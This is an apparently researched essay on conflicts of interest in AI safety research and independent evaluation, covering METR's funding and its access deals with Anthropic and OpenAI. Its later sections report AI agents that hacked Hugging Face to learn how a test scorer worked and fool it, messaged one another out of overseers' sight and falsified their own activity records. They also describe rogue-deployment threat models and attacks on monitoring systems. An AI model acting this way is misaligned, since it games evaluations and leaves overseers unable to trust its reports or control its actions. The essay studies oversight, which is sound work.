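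The best figures on topics in AI research come from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They took papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and compared those from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities. A paper with authors at several institutions counted partly towards each. They used a language model to identify research on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for keywords on narrower topics. The percentages below for those narrower topics are calculated from their counts.

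| Topic | University papers (3,578) | Company papers (1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability as a whole | 12% | 16% |
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and cheating on goals | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect the risks of AI in everyday use. The rows on medicine and misinformation support this conclusion, though universities may write more about medicine simply because many of them run hospitals. The other rows support it less well. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, and about twice the share to false answers and coding errors, which are among the most embarrassing faults of their own products. However, the counts for the narrow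 topics are small, and a keyword search will miss some papers.

A common reply to critics is that company researchers often publish findings that hurt their employers. Anthropic, for example, has published research on its models' tendency to flatter users, and has reported that people used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. Such publications are good evidence that a company tolerates some bad news, but they can't show how much it withholds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Reports of misuse are also easier for a company to publish than reports of a faulty product, because much of the blame falls on criminals.

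### Disclosure rules and a policy article

Scientific journals generally allow authors to have ties but require them to declare recent ones, going back three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. In the 2026 study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of papers had a tie, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the text. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Some of these authors may not have regarded a joint paper with a company employee as a competing interest. About a third of the academic editors who handled such papers also had ties, and none of the published papers mentioned the editors' ties. The true figures are probably higher, since public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on the editors' CVs.

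Readers can use a declaration of interests to decide which papers to check more carefully, but it doesn't reveal the studies a company suppressed, the researchers it chose not to fund, or an author's hope of a job there. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore want anyone who studies technology's effects on society to be financially independent of technology companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) reject complete separation because companies have data that nobody else can supply. They would instead penalise authors, reviewers and editors who fail to disclose ties, and have readers count independence as a strength when they weigh evidence. Their approach seems more workable for AI security, where a researcher with no link to a company may have no access to its models.

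Disclosure matters even more when researchers give policy advice. On 24 September 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It appeared during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Their bylines listed only universities and research institutes.

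Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 17 also had positions in business. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl), and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale). Future regulation might affect any of these companies. The positions were public, but a legislator who read the article would have had to look them up.

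Casper and colleagues also object to the argument that regulation should wait for stronger evidence. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models and report risk assessments. They argue that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They note that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests also called for more research when they wanted to delay regulation.

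This doesn't establish that company interests shaped the article, which had twelve other authors. It also recommended more transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents and perhaps a registry of capable models. None of these obviously favors industry, though the article left open what the law should require. The ties should have been disclosed whether or not the advice was good, so that readers could take them into account.

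In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies. Nobody in the group appears to have answered the criticism at length, although Casper and colleagues thank two of the 17, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions. All 17 published again on the subject with three others in July 2025, and this time they listed company positions, including those of Li, Stoica and Liang.

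### Who brings research to federal agencies

American agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mainly leaving out those shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When they checked it against comments they had marked by hand, about a fifth of the citations it extracted were wrong, and it had missed between 10% and 19%. They then compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length.

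| Commenter | Sources of all kinds, relative to businesses | Research articles, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | about 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | about 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | no clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses are therefore not overwhelming agencies with science, at least in public comments. Most of the sources they cite are websites, though some of these may contain serious technical reports. Tran and colleagues infer that businesses act as advocates, while civil society groups behave more like "honest brokers" who lay out a range of options. Citation counts can't establish that, because an advocate can cite 50 papers that all support one side. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their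 sources or whether regulators paid attention to them. Companies may also prefer to make their case in private meetings, as many policy experts told Wei and colleagues in interviews.

Universities have their own interests to promote. About 40% of the research university commenters cited came from their own institutions, compared with 16% for businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

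The table doesn't show who paid for the research. Tran and colleagues classified commenters by employer, so a professor with a large grant from Google counts as a university commenter, and a civil society group may cite company-funded papers without knowing it. Preprints made up 42% of the research that commenters cited. A preprint may not include a statement of its authors' interests, because no journal has required them to declare any. An official who wants to know who funded a preprint may have to search its authors' websites, as Abdalla and Abdalla did, and for many professors even that search will not identify the funder.

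## METR, an evaluator that takes no fees but needs access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is more open about its income than most professors who study AI. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of the most capable AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Elizabeth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became a separate organisation in December 2023.

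*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work for OpenAI and Anthropic consisted of informal trials before a model's release. The team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 warned at the time that it could not reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training). METR has since worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it contributed to AEF-1, a checklist for independent evaluations.

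### Donations and free tokens

METR is funded mostly by donations. The donors it names include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run from TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, but they give it access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge customers.

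With that much money, METR could probably pay for its own tokens on models that companies already sell, but it could not buy access to unreleased models.

METR has become stricter about donors. Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR would accept donations from employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this and METR's free access to models as examples of its own conflicting incentives. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs.

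Some of the money may still be linked to Anthropic. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic shareholder, supports METR through the grant-makers Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares belong to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Neither grant-maker is among the donors METR names, though METR's list is incomplete. If Bass is right, METR has an indirect conflict of interest, because some of its funding would depend on the value of a company it evaluates. Bass also finds METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive, which seems inconsistent with the reviews METR published in May and November 2026.

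METR also has an incentive to exaggerate danger. Its donors presumably give because they worry that people could lose control of AI, and they might give less if METR kept finding that the risk was negligible.

### Hiring in competition with the companies

In 2026 METR had about 35 people and advertised salaries of up to roughly $500,000. Its *Careers* page promises base pay "competitive with top AI labs". Barnes had written that the main limit on METR's research was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that hiring depended partly on fundraising because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

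Funding can hardly be the main limit any more. Even if all 35 earned $500,000, their salaries would cost $17.5 million a year, about a quarter of what donors committed in six months. But as a nonprofit, METR can't offer shares, which may earn an engineer at a frontier company more than their salary does. METR must therefore find people who have the skills those companies hire for and will accept less total pay.

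This is some evidence against von Knebel's view that the expertise is almost entirely inside the firms. An outside body can build a skilled team, but it has to pay roughly what the firms pay. A government could easily afford $17.5 million a year for a team of the same size. It would have more trouble paying the individual salaries, since few civil service pay scales approach $500,000.

### The Frontier Risk Report

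Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can, so tests at the time of release may come too late. METR wanted to know whether AI agents at work inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

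1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. Until it gave that approval, it could leave the pilot, and METR would not reveal that it had left.
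4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to block it. METR made small corrections and added some information in response.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. These findings were unfavorable to the four companies. Under some earlier agreements, METR would have had to submit its report to them for approval.

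Part of the evidence came from a METR employee who had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Someone at Anthropic had proposed the exercise. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have done it, because customers never see those systems.

Four companies finished, but because participants had the right to leave silently, readers can't know whether a fifth began and withdrew. If companies that expect bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

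METR also left some redactions unmarked. It mentioned one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective decision. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the text does not show where these would have appeared.

METR was unusually frank about why it accepted such terms. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It led METR to accept the silent exit and to object to relatively few redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

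Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal caution, provided the evaluator is equally strict about flattering claims. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, because a regulator with a small staff would want to know which company to inspect first, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to tell it. No company had to threaten METR to keep the comparisons out, since METR knew it would need access from all of them again.

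METR's admission doesn't show that its conclusions are wrong, and an evaluator that hid the same pressures would deserve less trust. But METR also has an interest in judging its own work favorably. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, while in its report on the pilot, METR says it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

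### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been willing to criticise a company by name. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has not paid METR to review them. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

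In a March 2026 review, METR explained how it judges redactions in such a report. It considers their scope, whether it agrees with the company's reasons for them, whether they fairly balance the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and how material they are. The second and third tests require METR to assess the company's reasons, which it could not do from the public version alone.

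METR's most critical review, in May 2026, covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of such automation causing a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown that people judge AI's effect on their own work badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research considerably without fully automating it.

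METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But by then METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. This matters to a regulator because a company that reaches the right answer with a poor argument may reach the wrong one about a more capable model.

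The public section relied heavily on evidence that readers couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other joint work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence out of the report, because Anthropic had made no specific redactions in this section for METR to comment on. A company can therefore avoid this scrutiny, intentionally or not, by leaving material out from the start instead of redacting it.

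METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published both its original review and a second one that accounted for the expected changes. It recommended the original to readers, so the revision did not erase the criticism. METR also kept its access, and three months later its staff began an 11-week study inside Anthropic. This is encouraging, but METR had agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the relationship would face a much harder test.

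In November METR went further and disputed what Anthropic had told the public about its own progress. After reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone with access to the company's data could have disputed this with confidence.

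### Three levels of access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators at frontier companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

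Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. The two sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply largely confirms what they said about new evaluators.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competitors and holds confidential material from them. In 2026 it also reported two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. *How we protect confidential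 information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. METR applies them to its own funding and relationships with companies as well as to the companies' secrets, so the public may not learn everything about METR's ties.

On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
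|---|---|---|---|
| First | Investigate a narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | See more information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly | None |
| Third | Work with access close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level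 access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

METR's terms are strong, but SecureBio's create an awkward incentive. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic will therefore make that decision after seeing SecureBio's findings. It has a fair reason to start new evaluators on a narrow task, because a careless one could leak instructions for a weapon. But it could have said in advance which standards of care and security SecureBio would have to meet to get the better terms, whatever the review concluded.

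Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its legal position, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, companies can use evaluators' need for access as leverage over what the evaluators report.

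Banks also get many more examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell works for a security vendor and is giving a general impression without having studied METR's work. But the six are already about a sixth of METR's staff, so METR could not place teams of this size at all the frontier companies and continue its other work. Anthropic says it is also working with Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, and is talking to others.

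### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Besides the six embedded staff, other METR people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

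METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate was based mainly on an index that combines many standard test results into one score. Anthropic's score on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

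About 80% of the speed-up came from the use of AI, by METR's very uncertain estimate, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. As a rough illustration, suppose that the pace had exactly doubled and that the causes simply add up. The share of the increase that did not come from AI would then be 20%, so without AI the company would have progressed at

1 + 0.20 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

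times its old pace. The real causes probably don't add up so neatly, because better tools also make the researchers' other ideas pay off sooner.

METR had data that no outsider could have collected. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of training methods over time, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

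The headline number did not change much as a result. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer models that the company had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. But as Mowshowitz points out, someone who saw only public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the usual rate. METR could also see three later models, which finished training between July and October, and they showed that the faster pace had continued.

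Access mattered more for finding the cause of the speed-up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, had used public data to infer that progress was speeding up but could not establish why. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and said this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for a third party to survey or interview the company's staff. METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the cause and concluded that most of the current speed-up came from AI, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

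Access also let METR see which internal evidence deserved little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them, and because finishing some of their own tasks sooner doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

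According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR reported that the team still disagreed considerably after 11 weeks, although most people on the project had come to believe that the pace had roughly doubled. These outside experts changed their minds once they had better data, which suggests that on this question they had lacked access more than skill.

METR also needed help to understand the data. It worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it considered the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. The two employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator in this position can check a company's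 figures and reject its interpretation, but it may not notice if the employees helping it leave out something important, which could happen even if they were honest.

### Redactions and a job discussion

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, more detailed estimates of the speed-up and the full description of the data METR had seen. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

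Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave a longer defence in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right choice.

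His argument about safety is serious, and it is an example of the conflict of obligation that evaluators face over weapons. But safety and commercial interest favour the same redactions, because Anthropic would want to hide its most productive methods from competitors even if they were harmless. Outsiders can't tell how much it would have published if safety had been its only concern.

METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than METR would like, because readers cannot see some of the evidence. Much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Independent readers would have been most useful on those points. METR did provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

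Even if the full report stays unpublished, a government body could read it in confidence and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study, suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report and whatever else it knows on the subject. That would protect most of the secrets, and Anthropic would no longer decide who outside METR could check the work. But Congress would need advisers who could understand it.

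The study appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. McCandlish said that the work with METR had begun earlier in the year, and the timing alone is not evidence that the company used the study to promote the sale. But it is unclear whether the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. The news that its models were improving twice as fast as before might worry regulators but delight investors. Investors would also welcome redactions meant to keep competitors behind.

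METR also disclosed that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, which gave that person a reason not to displease the company. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure is less useful than usual here because Anthropic had redacted most of what a wary reader would need to check.

Recusal would have been the cleaner solution, but a small organisation like METR can't easily replace someone who understands how frontier models are built and has spent weeks learning how one company measures its progress. That knowledge also makes the person more attractive to Anthropic, so METR will probably face the same problem each time it sends capable staff inside a company.

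## OpenAI's outside investigators and assessors

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software when about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could fool it.

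After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the break-in. They agreed on terms on 29 July. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

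### Six days on OpenAI's premises

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was worth asking because an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit as instructed. But the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the investigators could assess the test's role but not that of OpenAI's training. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

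OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. It chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. This is reasonable for an inquiry into the attacks on Hugging Face, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

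The investigators originally had two days. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' activity, then about 200 more, and on the last evening all 1.2 million entries from the main message board. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts they had been given. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

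OpenAI then invited the investigators a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search similar to one they had proposed. When they repeated the tracing, they linked 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set, though six of these links were less certain. With one miss in a sample of 100, the true share of messages from outside the set could be as high as about 5%, so the result is consistent with their estimate that these agents had produced well over 95% of the messages.

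The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the report would have left out the falsification, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry, but the investigators had no right to insist on it.

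### What the investigators could not check

The outside investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of records.

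Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the records had been put together. Several findings depended on OpenAI's help. One of its researchers worked with them to check that another 18.8 million entries in the same store did not look like messages between agents. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that the team could test its reconstructed timeline. On some other points they had only the company's word, for example that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. They attribute such statements to OpenAI, so readers can at least see which parts rest on trust.

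Skill was also a problem, and more access would not have solved it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. The analysing agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case they failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Greenblatt later wrote that good methods for overseeing many agents working together were lacking, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

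### Who edited the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It commented on three drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that, apart from the gaps they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

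The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not vouch for it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company had also engaged other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

Like METR in its Frontier Risk Report, Wijk and colleagues admit that they thought about future access. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The worry is understandable, but it gives companies an advantage they would not have if investigations were compulsory.

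Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed about whether to call the report independent. One critic argued that no other industry would use the word for a report that the company could edit. The critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested a law to require it after serious incidents. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that the report was much better than having only the company's version.

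The report was detailed and embarrassing, so OpenAI did not use its editing rights to suppress the main story. But OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, three weeks before publication, so the report does not show how the company would have treated a serious finding it had not yet disclosed.

In a separate exercise that summer, under much stricter publication terms, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public received a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed not to independently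 disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

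OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Wall Street Journal reports quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter said the company had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It later referred to a "significant breach of trust" but did not publicly explain it.

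The researchers gave a quite different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR had been his job, and said he believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that the remaining staff would now be afraid to speak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports all three statements.

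Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping the details private, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral. But even by OpenAI's account, contact with an outside safety organisation seems to have been part of the case against them. An employee who gets a question from an evaluator now has good reason to wonder which answers could put their job at risk.

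In October the three wrote to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models and allow open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Written rules would be the easiest of the recommendations to check, and they would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff.

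California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations, but they concern whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded. Like the tobacco lawsuits, this one might expose documents that no outside researcher could demand.

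### The agreements of 16 November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
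|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
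| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

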